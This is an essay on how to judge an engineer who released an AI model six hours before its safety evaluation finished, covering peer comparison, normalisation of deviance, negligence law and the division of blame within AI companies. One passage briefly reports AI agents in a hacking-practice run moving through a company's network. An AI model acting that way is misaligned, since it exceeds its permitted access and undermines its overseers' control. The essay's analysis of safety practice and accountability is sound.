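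Professionals also overestimate how well their profession performs. Meadow and Sunstein found in *Statistics, Not Experts* (2001) that doctors' beliefs about the ordinary standard of care were too optimistic. A later study by Meadow, Bell and Sunstein, *Statistics, Not Memories*, compared the recollections of 302 obstetricians with published figures on steroid treatment for women in preterm labour. Use rose from 8% in 1985 to 75% in 2000, and the obstetricians consistently remembered it as more common than it had been.

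Such errors count against the engineer. If 9 of 12 peers would have released the model early, but 3 of those 9 mistakenly believe they would have waited, only 6 will say they would have released it. Fear has the same effect, because a peer who says yes is admitting to a habit the company might punish. The answers should therefore be anonymous. Loyalty to a colleague could lead some peers to say yes when they would have waited, though Graber and colleagues saw little sign of such loyalty among their doctors.

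Records of what people did are better evidence than peers' predictions of what they would do. If the release logs show that the team released 31 of its last 40 models before their evaluations had finished, the manager hardly needs to ask a panel. If the departure was a slip, such as picking the wrong server, he can ask peers to use the same release tool in a realistic exercise, late in the day and with other work to do, and count how many make the same mistake.

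### Which peers count

The main difficulty is choosing the comparison class, the group whose likely conduct is compared with the engineer's. Each choice can lead to a different conclusion about the engineer, as these invented results show.

| Comparison class | Result | Verdict on the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Release engineers on her team | 9 of 12 would have released the model early | She passes |
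| Release engineers elsewhere in the company | 3 of 12 would have | She fails |
| Release engineers at other AI companies | Nobody will share the records | No verdict |
| Aircraft engineers asked to sign off an unfinished inspection | None of 12 would have | She fails badly |

The engineer's own team is usually the best comparison group for deciding on a sanction, because its members share her manager, tools and deadlines. An engineer on a careful team would therefore fail the test for an act that would pass on a careless team. This may seem to reward careless teams, but the engineer on the careful team had colleagues who showed her how to do the job properly. An engineer who recently transferred from a careful team to a careless one also knew better, and the manager should take that into account.

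The other classes of professionals are more useful for judging the company than for judging the developer. Aircraft engineers work to standards that their industry developed over decades, often after fatal accidents, so their circumstances differ from those of someone releasing an AI model. Their answers still give the company a reason to ask why its release button works while a test is running.

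The date matters as well. Most obstetricians did not give steroids in 1985, but by 2000 most did. AI companies change their practices much faster, so the panel should judge the engineer by what her peers were doing in the month she departed from the protocol. The company should also choose the comparison group before it collects any answers, preferably with her agreement, so that managers can't keep trying different groups until they get the verdict they want.

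Comparisons between companies are hard because only a handful develop the most advanced models. Each may have only two or three people in some jobs, and many of these people know or compete with each other. Companies are also reluctant to show rivals a file on a failed release. Outside assessors who have worked with several companies could describe common practice in general terms, if their contracts allow it.

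Some roles have no precedent. The OpenAI staff who advised against stopping the ExploitGym run in June 2026 had to decide what to do about AI agents moving through the company's network. Security staff elsewhere could say how they would have investigated the alert, but most of them deal with human intruders rather than AI agents that have been asked to practise hacking. A panel might have to judge parts of the decision separately and admit that nobody is qualified to judge the whole.

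### What is known about testing practice

Much of what outsiders know about the time companies allow for testing comes from anonymous staff. Ayag, writing for the news site Rappler, says the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date. One of three employees said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though its spokesperson acknowledged the process had been stressful for staff.

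The pressure seems to have grown the following year. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that testers who used to have months now had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gives the testing time as six months for GPT-4 and less than a week in some later cases. Both articles draw on the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate each other. Faster, more automated tests might also explain part of the reduction, but a tester quoted in the report called it reckless.

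OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards, and has let several organisations read a model's chain of thought. Removing safeguards helps testers find out what a model can do. But an early version may behave differently from the one the public receives, so an evaluation that finishes on time can still miss changes the company makes afterwards.

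OpenAI's newer safety reviews and Anthropic's disclosures about its 2024 evaluations concern schedules and methods that companies chose. They don't show how often individual engineers release a model before a required test has finished, the figure needed for a comparison with other companies. An engineer who stopped testing after four days when her company allowed five can't use that schedule as evidence that her peers would have done the same.

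### When everyone departs

Peers can all be wrong about the same thing. In her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens, which she called the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they come to see the departure as normal. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply her idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

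For years before the Challenger disaster, engineers had documented hot gas eroding the O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe flight made the erosion seem more acceptable. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because of the cold. By then they had to prove that a launch would be unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

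People who take one of Reason's muddy shortcuts know where the paved path is, but the managers who approved the Challenger launch believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues emphasise that a company can therefore complete all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster.

They identify four mechanisms behind this drift, all of which could affect the engineer's team. Deadlines make the last hours of an evaluation look like an obstacle. The people who designed the evaluation may work in another department and never learn that the release team stops it at 90%. An auditor who has worked with the team for years may stop questioning the habit. And a run of early releases that cause no harm gives the team false assurance that stopping early is safe.

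That assurance is weak. Suppose the last 10% of the evaluation reveals a serious problem in 1 of every 50 models. The team would still have about a 55% chance (0.98 to the power of 30) of releasing 30 models early without missing a serious problem. Even if the true rate were nearly 1 in 10, the chance would be about 5%.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are visible at the leading AI companies, but they concede that their paper is conceptual and offers no proof. To tell whether a company that changes its safety rules is drifting or learning, they suggest checking whether the changes follow new safety information or competitive events. The record is mixed by that standard. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute deadline for severe alerts after a breach, which looks like learning, but Anthropic's narrower commitment to delay development depends partly on whether it is ahead of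 its rivals. Two changes are too few to establish a pattern.

If a whole team has drifted from the protocol, 12 honest peers will say that they too would have released the model early, and everyone passes the substitution test. Comparing the developer with people outside the team may not help, because in a young industry without mature standards, common practice becomes the baseline. Courts can reject common practice as a defence for a similar reason. In Judge Learned Hand's words, "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind (quoted in Peters, 2024).

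The answer to this objection is that passing the test clears the engineer without approving what she did. If nine of her peers would have done the same, the company knows it has an unsafe practice and that sanctioning her won't end it. Some versions of the test require managers to follow up. Baines Simmons (2009), an aviation safety consultancy, adds a "routine test", where managers ask whether the act happens often to the individual or in the organisation. A decision tree from the Australian electricity company Hydro Tasmania (2026) includes questions about the workgroup's history of unsafe acts and whether the supervisor knew of the behaviour. One possible outcome is an investigation of the supervisor's performance.

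The company should also consider why three peers would have waited. They may have joined recently from a more careful team, or remember an evaluation that found something in its last hour. Their reasons can help show whether the last six hours matter. If those hours do matter, the company should change the schedule, disable the release button during tests, and tell everyone when it will start enforcing the rule. An engineer who finds a way to release a model early after that date can no longer defend herself by pointing to what her colleagues used to do.

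## What negligence law expects of the people who build AI

A court might judge the engineer by a different standard than her manager would. Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's network using the model she released six hours early, and a patient suffers lasting harm because his doctors can't look up his allergies. He may sue for negligence, normally against the company, because employers are legally responsible for careless acts that their employees commit at work. He would still have to prove that somebody was careless. The court would decide whether he gets compensation, not whether she keeps her job. Managers also call people "negligent" when they discipline them, but often don't mean what a court means by it.

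### Duty, breach, causation and damage

According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the patient would have to prove that each of four things is more likely than not: the defendant owed him a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, he suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused the injury.

Duty is usually easy to establish, because American courts tend to hold that everyone has a duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. An AI company might still dispute that it had a duty here, since courts don't generally require people to prevent strangers' crimes. The patient would reply that the company increased the danger by releasing the model.

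A breach is a failure to take enough care. Releasing a model six hours before a required evaluation finishes is good evidence of a breach, but a court would also want to know what those hours were for and how much of a burden waiting would have been.

Causation has two parts. The patient must first show that he would have escaped injury if the engineer had waited. That requires three things: the last six hours would have revealed the model's skill at hacking, the company would then have held the model back or added safeguards, and the criminals would have failed without its help. If each step was 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 51%, just over the 50% he must exceed. At 75% each, the chance is 42% and he loses, even though releasing the model early may have been careless.

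He must also show that his injury was not too remote from the breach. The company might argue that the criminals' attack broke the chain of events. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated such hijackers as foreseeable, and a company that tests its models for hacking skill would struggle to claim that it had not considered hackers. Its argument would be stronger if an outsider had retrained the model and changed its behaviour. Choi is not persuaded by the argument that the blame lies with the model's unpredictability, because the company chose to release a volatile system without proper controls.

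A negligence claim requires damage. As Choi points out, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic ticket but isn't liable for negligence. If nobody had misused the engineer's model, there would be nothing to sue over, however careless she had been. Courts also often reject claims for purely financial losses, so the patient has a stronger claim than a business that lost sales while the network was down.

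### Reasonable care and customary care

Most arguments about negligence concern breach, and the outcome can depend on which standard of care the court applies. The ordinary standard is reasonable care, or what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same situation. Courts make little allowance for the individual's limitations. Choi gives the example of a newly licensed teenager, who has to drive as carefully as everyone else.

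He thinks courts would expect anyone who builds AI models, hobbyist or well-paid expert, to know the techniques in common use, but not to have adopted the latest research. The knowledge courts require would depend on the job, so someone who cleans training data would not need to know what a senior researcher knows.

US law has traditionally held doctors and lawyers to a different standard, customary care. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) explains that the jury may decide only whether the professional departed from the field's customs, not whether those customs were sensible. Expert witnesses usually have to say what the customs are. A doctor who belongs to a minority school of thought can defend herself by showing that she followed its practices, even if most doctors disapprove of them.

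A profession's customs may be stricter or more lax than what a jury would demand, so Choi rejects the common assumption that professionals face a higher standard than everyone else. He thinks the law uses the customary standard because some patients die and some clients lose their cases however good the work was, and jurors are too quick to find fault when that happens. The anaesthesiologists showed this outcome bias when they rated identical care. The customary standard reduces its effect by having courts ask experts about the practice instead of asking jurors about the result.

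### Bolam and Bolitho

The best-known English version of the professional standard comes from a case about electroconvulsive therapy, which treats mental illness by passing a current through the brain to cause a seizure. In 1954 John Bolam had this treatment at Friern Hospital in London. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, nobody held him down, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis.

Experts at the Bolam trial in February 1957 disagreed about the doctor's conduct. A psychiatrist called by Bolam said the lack of restraint was "foolhardy" and that he always warned patients of the dangers, according to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*. Other witnesses thought the doctor had acted properly, and several saw no need to mention the risk of fractures. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion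 accepts as proper, even if other doctors take the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital. English courts now apply this test to professionals in all fields, according to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*.

The *Bolam* test is easier to pass than the substitution test. Johnston's version of the substitution test requires that most of the engineer's peers would have acted as she did. Under *Bolam*, three peers out of 12 might be enough, if they were responsible people with a considered view.

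The danger is that a profession can excuse its own bad habits. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test”* (1995), an article in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, urged courts to take back control over what doctors owe their patients. Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, partly did so in *Bolitho*.

Patrick Bolitho was two years old when he went into St Bartholomew's Hospital with croup in January 1984. He had trouble breathing, and a nurse called for the senior doctor, who did not come. His breathing later failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. The hospital accepted that a doctor should have seen him. It argued that a visit would have made no difference, because the doctor would not have put a tube into his windpipe, which was the only thing that could have saved him. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted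 the tube.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a defendant needs more than distinguished experts on her side. The judge must be satisfied that their opinion has a logical basis, meaning that they weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. He expected judges to reject professional opinion rarely. He accepted it in this case because putting a tube into a small child's windpipe has its own dangers, and Patrick's family lost. The Bolam test thus survived (*The Bolam Test Lives On*, 1998). The UK Supreme Court (2023) has since confirmed both the test and the exception for opinion without a logical basis, which it also described as applying in "a rare case".

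Suppose several respected release engineers testify that they always stop this evaluation at 90%, because the last 10% has never changed a result. A judge following *Bolitho* could ask how many models they based this on and how bad a missed problem might be. If they had never considered either question, their opinion would probably not protect the engineer. Their opinion would probably be enough if they could show that the last 10% measured only the model's speed.

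*Bolitho* also matters for causation when someone fails to act. The court has to decide what the doctor would have done if she had come and, if she would have done nothing useful, whether that would also have been negligent. Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority*, calls this problem "secondary negligence". An AI company might similarly argue that finishing an evaluation would have made no difference, because its head of research would have released the model whatever the result. Under *Bolitho*, this argument works only if releasing the model despite the result would not have been negligent.

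### When a whole trade is careless

American courts are more willing to reject common practice outside the professions. The leading judgment concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. A gale struck off New Jersey, and two barges sank with their cargo. The weather bureau had forecast strengthening winds in a broadcast the evening before, early enough for the tugs to take shelter, but neither captain heard it because their radios were broken.

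In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with them. He wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could do little once a storm had begun.

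That famous sentence went further than the case required. Hand found no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others didn't. Where some people had thought a device necessary, he was willing to say they were right and "the others too slack". An AI company could face the same argument if a competitor had made it impossible to release its own models while a test was running.

Hand also had unusually good evidence. Four other tows had heard the milder morning forecast and taken shelter, so he knew what experienced captains had done in the same weather and did not have to rely on experts' opinions of what they would do. The captains of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* owned the broken radios, but Hand did not blame them. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked the radios, and the court treated the lack of a working set as a defect in the tug.

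Courts have occasionally treated doctors in the same way. Go Syfert's *The T.J. Hooper* lists later judgments that cite Hand's, and one of them recalls *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Ophthalmologists at the time did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Washington Supreme Court held an ophthalmology practice negligent for omitting this cheap, harmless test, although nearly all other ophthalmologists would have done the same.

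The table applies each standard to an engineer whose competent peers mostly stop the evaluation at 90%.

| Standard | What the court decides | Likely result for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Whether a prudent person in her position would have waited | Her peers' habit helps her, but the jury may find them all careless. |
| Customary care | Whether she departed from her profession's accepted practice | She was not negligent. |
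| *Bolam*, as qualified by *Bolitho* | Whether a responsible body of professionals supports what she did, for reasons that withstand logical analysis | She was not negligent if her peers can defend stopping at 90%. |

### The Hand formula

If common practice doesn't settle the matter, a court needs some other way to decide which precautions a prudent person would take. Hand suggested one 15 years later, in a case about a barge called the *Anna C*. On 4 January 1944, the barge broke loose in New York Harbor after another company's crew had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee responsible for it had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

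Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of taking adequate precautions. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

In other words, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

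Suppose an evaluation would delay a model's release by a week, cost the company $2 million, and eliminate a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss, P × L, is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. This is more than $2 million, so skipping the evaluation is negligent. It would stop being negligent if the probability fell below 0.4%.

The formula also applies to part of a precaution. The engineer skipped six hours, which is 1/28 of a week, so if each hour of delay costs the same, waiting would have cost about $71,000. Waiting was worth it if those hours had more than about a 1 in 7,000 chance of preventing the $500 million loss.

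These answers depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If one expert puts the probability at 1% and another at 0.1%, the expected loss falls from $5 million to $500,000, and the full evaluation no longer looks worth its cost. Both experts could be honest and well informed, since a new model has no accident record. The size of the loss is just as uncertain. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cause more damage than the whole industry could pay for. The formula counts all of that damage, but a company that could pay only $10 billion has little financial reason to take more care over a possible $100 billion disaster than over a $10 billion one.

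It still makes sense for a company to attempt this calculation, because it controls many of the inputs. Executives agree the delivery date, so they largely decide what a week's delay costs. They also decide how many people can use the model on the first day and what safeguards it has, which affects how large a loss could be. The engineer decides none of this and may never have seen the figures. A company that requires the evaluation has in effect already judged that it is worth waiting for, and shouldn't want her to redo the calculation at midnight with worse information.

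Hand was writing about "the owner's duty". The *Anna C*'s owner recovered only two-thirds of the losses from her sinking because the bargee had been away, but the court did not decide whether the bargee deserved punishment. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and held only that someone should have been aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence. Hand took the bargee's invented story about where he had been as evidence that the bargee had no excuse.

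The formula fits an individual engineer better when the precaution is small and within her control. If a five-minute call to the safety lead had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a $500 million loss, its expected benefit was $500. An engineer who has a doubt doesn't need to know the company's finances to see that she should make that call.

### Are AI developers professionals?

American courts have generally refused to treat people who make software as professionals. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to recognise "computer malpractice", because it did not think work should carry greater liability just for being complex and commercially important. There have been exceptions, such as *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which an appeals court upheld a professional standard for an accounting firm that had advised a client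 on buying a computer system. Where a court refuses to apply a professional standard, the victim can still sue for ordinary negligence, and the defendant can't defeat the claim just by showing that they followed the customs of the trade.

Choi argues that an occupation deserves the customary standard if its practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, if bad outcomes are therefore unavoidable, and if society needs the service anyway. He has argued that conventional software development meets these conditions. He thinks courts have been wrong to look instead at licences, degrees and codes of ethics, because medicine and law had chaotic versions of all three when courts first gave them special treatment.

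*AI Malpractice* questions whether people who build AI models should be held to customary care, the standard that judges professionals by the accepted practices of their field. Society did not yet depend on AI in 2024 as it depended on other software. The paper also suggests that the work leaves less room for judgement, because most people who train models use standard software and adjust a limited number of settings, usually to values that have worked before. It recommends strict liability for now, meaning that the company pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. It predicts that as AI becomes part of ordinary life, courts will move to reasonable care where experts agree on good practice, and to customary care where they don't.

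Choi draws a historical parallel with aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute classed flying as an "ultrahazardous" activity, partly because pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars and partly because air travel was not yet common or essential. Choi would let the legal standard change as those conditions change.

Choi is less definite in his other 2024 article, which says that customary care is arguably the better fit for AI because practices are changing so fast. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider different tasks separately. Deciding whether a new evaluation is good enough to detect a dangerous ability takes a great deal of judgement, and experts disagree about it, so a court might well defer to them. Waiting for a required evaluation to finish takes almost no judgement. The engineer who released her model early would therefore gain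 little from being treated as a professional, unless other engineers could give a technical reason for stopping the evaluation when she did.

Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), wants to make AI engineering a profession whether or not it already resembles one. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to train, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical rules, and they could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard. She replies to Choi that the field's youth and lack of agreed standards are reasons to create a profession, because doing so would force the field to mature.

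Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools built to diagnose or predict COVID-19. Reviewers found basic errors in how their makers had trained and tested them, and one review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use. Some teams had built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks. Professional training might have prevented the errors, but managers usually set such schedules, and a licensed engineer may rush as badly as an unlicensed one.

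Sharma answers that a profession would give engineers the power to resist. An engineer who would lose her licence over an early release can give a better reason for refusing it than one who is only uncomfortable. I expect this to help most with clear rules, such as a requirement to finish a test.

Licensing would help less where the rules are vague. The licensing body would investigate the engineer, who has a licence, but not the director who set the date, who may not have one. Engineers who fear for their livelihoods may also report fewer of their own errors, as Reason warned.

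A more modest approach would keep the ordinary standard and compare the engineer with a "reasonable AI developer". Courts could start doing this without new laws or licensing bodies, and Choi's account of what a prudent model-builder should know gives them a rough outline. Filling in that outline is difficult because jurors have no everyday experience of evaluations and experts may contradict each other.

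Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest treating an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This could help a court decide whether a company built adequate safeguards, but it is poor evidence about any one person, since someone may have skipped the last test on a model with excellent safeguards, and a careful engineer may work on a badly protected one.

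### Company safety frameworks as a standard of care

The safety frameworks that AI companies publish might give courts something more definite. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and can use such standards as evidence of it. They mean documents like the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Choi is more doubtful about that framework, because it relies on human judgement to choose measurements and thresholds.

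Parts of the companies' own frameworks and procedures are clearer. A jury could easily apply OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for severe alerts. American courts generally allow juries to consider a company's breach of its own rules, but don't treat it as conclusive. If a breach were conclusive, a cautious company with strict rules could lose a case that a careless company with no rules would win, and lawyers would advise companies to promise less.

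California's SB 53 strengthens the victim's argument because it requires the largest companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Breaking a statute, such as a traffic law, can prove negligence by itself. A company would reply that only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and that many of the promises in its framework are too vague to set a clear standard the way a speed limit does. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have written a duty of reasonable care into law, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

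Lawsuits may eventually settle some of this. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o, and their complaint also names Sam Altman and unidentified employees as defendants. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. Other cases end before a court has to define proper care. In January 2026, Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed to settle several families' claims about harm to teenagers. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could produce a ruling on what a company's internal policies required, though a state enforcement action differs from a victim's negligence claim.

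The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. The institute is drafting principles, which will not bind anyone unless courts or legislatures adopt them, and its projects often take years. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive might have made European rules more uniform, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

Even if a court adopted a company's framework as the standard of care, that standard would apply mostly to the company, because these frameworks give individual engineers few instructions.

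### Gross negligence and the European aviation rule

Some rules protect people who were merely careless but not people who were grossly negligent. Choi defines gross negligence as a failure to use even slight care, and California courts also apply the term to an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. An engineer who overlooks one line of a long checklist may be negligent, but releasing a model without checking whether anyone has tested it is closer to gross negligence.

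Gross negligence differs from recklessness because it doesn't always require awareness of the danger, so an engineer who never checked can be grossly negligent despite sincerely believing that everything was fine. The line between gross and ordinary negligence is unclear. In *Carroll Towing*, Judge Hand reviewed earlier cases about absent barge attendants and found that one judge had called the absence "gross negligence" while others had not thought it negligent.

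European aviation law excludes gross negligence from the protection of just culture. EU Regulation 376/2014, on reporting safety incidents in civil aviation, defines just culture as one in which people are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but in which "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts" are not tolerated.

The regulation applies this definition by barring employers from penalising staff on the basis of incident reports made by them or their colleagues. The protection does not apply if the person committed wilful misconduct, or showed both a serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility. In the second case, the failure must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised aviation safety. Each airline or other organisation must consult its staff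 representatives and then adopt internal rules explaining how it will apply these principles.

AI companies do not have to follow this regulation when they build models, but its definition would be useful to them. Because the definition takes account of experience and training, it protects a new engineer who did what she had been taught, whereas a court applying reasonable care might compare her with a fully competent engineer. It also covers serious departures that happened to hurt nobody. The phrase "wilful violations" is less helpful because, read literally, it would include routine shortcuts that a whole team takes with its manager's knowledge. A company that borrowed the definition would need to say whether it included those shortcuts.

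### Why liability and discipline can come apart

Whether a person deserves a sanction is a separate question from whether a victim has a good claim, and either can be true without the other.

| What happened | Could a victim win compensation for negligence? | Does the engineer deserve a sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody taught a new engineer to read the test display, and she releases a model that injures someone. | Probably | No |
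| An engineer changes a failed result to a pass, but a colleague notices before the release. | No, because there was no damage | Probably |
| An engineer dismisses a clear warning, and the model injures people in the way it described. | Probably | Probably |
| An engineer finishes every required test, and a danger that nobody could have foreseen injures someone. | Probably not | No |

The new engineer's case is the hardest for managers to accept. A court may find that the release fell below the proper standard and order the company to pay. That can be fair, since the company could have trained the engineer, and dismissing her would not compensate the injured person, who did nothing wrong.

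The falsified result is the opposite case. The colleague noticed it, through luck or a sharp eye, before anyone was injured, so no court will award damages. But the engineer who changed the record would have acted the same way if nobody had noticed. Her manager has every reason to act without waiting for a lawsuit to show whether her conduct was serious, because whether anyone sues depends on chance.

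A settlement is even weaker evidence than a verdict about whether one engineer behaved badly. Companies settle to save legal costs, to keep documents private or to avoid an unpredictable jury, and none of these reasons depends on what the engineer did.

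## Dividing responsibility among staff, managers, companies and contractors

The manager deciding whether to sanction the engineer needs to know which employee was most at fault. The engineer released the model six hours early, but a director had promised it to customers for that day, another team had built a release tool that works while a test is running, and an executive had approved the launch. A patient who sues the AI company doesn't need to divide the blame this way, because the company normally pays regardless of which employee was most at fault.

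The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than blame only whoever was in charge or the organisation as a whole.

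He was also unimpressed by officials who say that someone else would have done it if they had refused. This is a weaker claim than the substitution test requires. The director needed only one willing colleague to press the button in the engineer's place, but the engineer passes the test only if most comparable colleagues would have pressed it.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that a dangerous software fault may have no single author, because teams write programs in pieces, often on top of other companies' code. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. She also noted that people treat "bugs" as inevitable, although somebody wrote the code and somebody else decided how to test it.

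### Why shares of blame don't add up to 100%

Responsibility is hard to divide partly because the word has several meanings. Task responsibility is the work that comes with a job, so an evaluation lead is responsible for finishing the tests even if nothing goes wrong. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for what happened. Legal responsibility means that a court or regulator can punish someone or make them pay. When an untrained engineer departs from a protocol, the task may have been hers, but her supervisor may deserve the blame and the company may have to pay.

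One person's blame for a failure doesn't have to shrink because someone else is also to blame. Suppose a release needs two signatures, and both reviewers sign without reading the results. Either could have stopped the release alone, so each is as much to blame as if she had been the only reviewer. Damages are different, because a court that awards $10 million has to divide a fixed sum, and if the company pays 70%, somebody else pays 30%.

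The combined blame of the individuals involved can also be close to zero. One team might shorten a test because it reasonably believes the model can't reach the internet, while another loosens the internet controls because it reasonably believes the test is thorough. If no rule required them to consult each other and nobody could have foreseen the problem, the company has a serious failure for which there may be no individual to blame.

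A manager who has good reasons to blame the director should still judge the engineer separately. Those reasons don't by themselves excuse her, and he shouldn't punish her more severely because he can't punish the director.

### Four questions for everyone involved

A practical way to divide responsibility is to ask what each person's job was, what they knew, what they could have changed, and whether they could have stopped the work. The table gives invented answers for the early release.

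| Person | Their job | What they knew | What they could have changed | Could they have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | To release the model once its evaluation had finished | The test had six hours left. | When she pressed the button | Yes, by waiting |
| Designer of the release tool | To make the tool safe to use | Two engineers had complained about a green tick beside unfinished tests. | The tick and the button | Not that night |
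| Director | To agree the delivery date | Training would end 72 hours before the deadline, and the evaluation takes 78. | The date | Yes |
| Executive | To approve the launch | A summary listed the evaluation as complete. | She could have asked to see the result. | Yes |

The answers matter most in combination. The designer knew about the confusing tick but had no power over that night's release, so his fault, if any, lies in the weeks before it. The executive had the power to stop the launch but didn't know she needed to. Only the director both knew that the rule and the date were incompatible and could have moved the date.

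People who know about a danger but can't stop the work should tell someone who can. If the designer forwarded both complaints to his manager and heard nothing, he did most of what his position allowed. An executive's ignorance needs more examination because she may have chosen it. If she told her staff to send her only one-line summaries because details "slow things down", she helped cause her own ignorance.

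### Applying the same tests to managers

The four tests apply to senior staff as well as junior staff. A director who kept the launch date after reading a warning that the model could help criminals may have been reckless. An executive who approved a launch at 1 a.m. after a 20-hour day was as tired as any engineer on the same schedule, though she probably had more freedom to postpone her decision.

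The foresight test is harder to apply to managers, because safety protocols usually set rules for engineers but not for the people who set delivery dates. If no rule required the director to check that the schedule left time for the evaluation, he did not depart from the protocol. A company that applies the test mechanically will therefore find departures only among junior staff. It can correct this by writing rules for managers too, such as requiring whoever agrees a delivery date to record how long the evaluations take and who confirmed that figure.

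The substitution test compares the director with other directors who have similar customers and targets. If most of them would also have promised to deliver by Friday, the company should look at who rewards early delivery. If most would have called the evaluation team first, he needs a better explanation than pressure, because they face similar pressure.

The executive may rely on her staff's summaries, because nobody running a large company can personally check every log. She loses that excuse if the summary said "essentially complete" and she didn't ask what was missing. But if the engineer had falsified the summary, the executive would be among the people deceived.

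### Why the employer usually pays

Vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* in the United States, makes employers pay for employees' negligence. The victim doesn't have to prove that the company itself was careless. The usual justifications are that the company profits from the work, can insure against accidents and is best placed to prevent them.

A company is vicariously liable only if the employee was acting in the course of her job. The engineer who released her model early was doing her job badly, so her company would remain liable even though it had forbidden early releases. A saboteur's employer has a better defence. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who put the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

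Vicarious liability doesn't cancel the employee's own liability. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers compensated the father, then recovered the money from the son. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims in ordinary cases. California law generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, so an AI company there would probably struggle to recover its losses from an engineer who made an honest error.

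A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or checking the contractor. Courts also refuse to let companies hand over responsibility for some duties, particularly when the work is unusually dangerous. Nobody knows how far these exceptions apply when a contractor tests an AI model's hacking capabilities.

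### Whom the law penalises

AI laws mostly put duties on companies. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at these companies but gives them no safety duties of their own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these fines applies to the engineer who skipped a test or the executive who approved the release.

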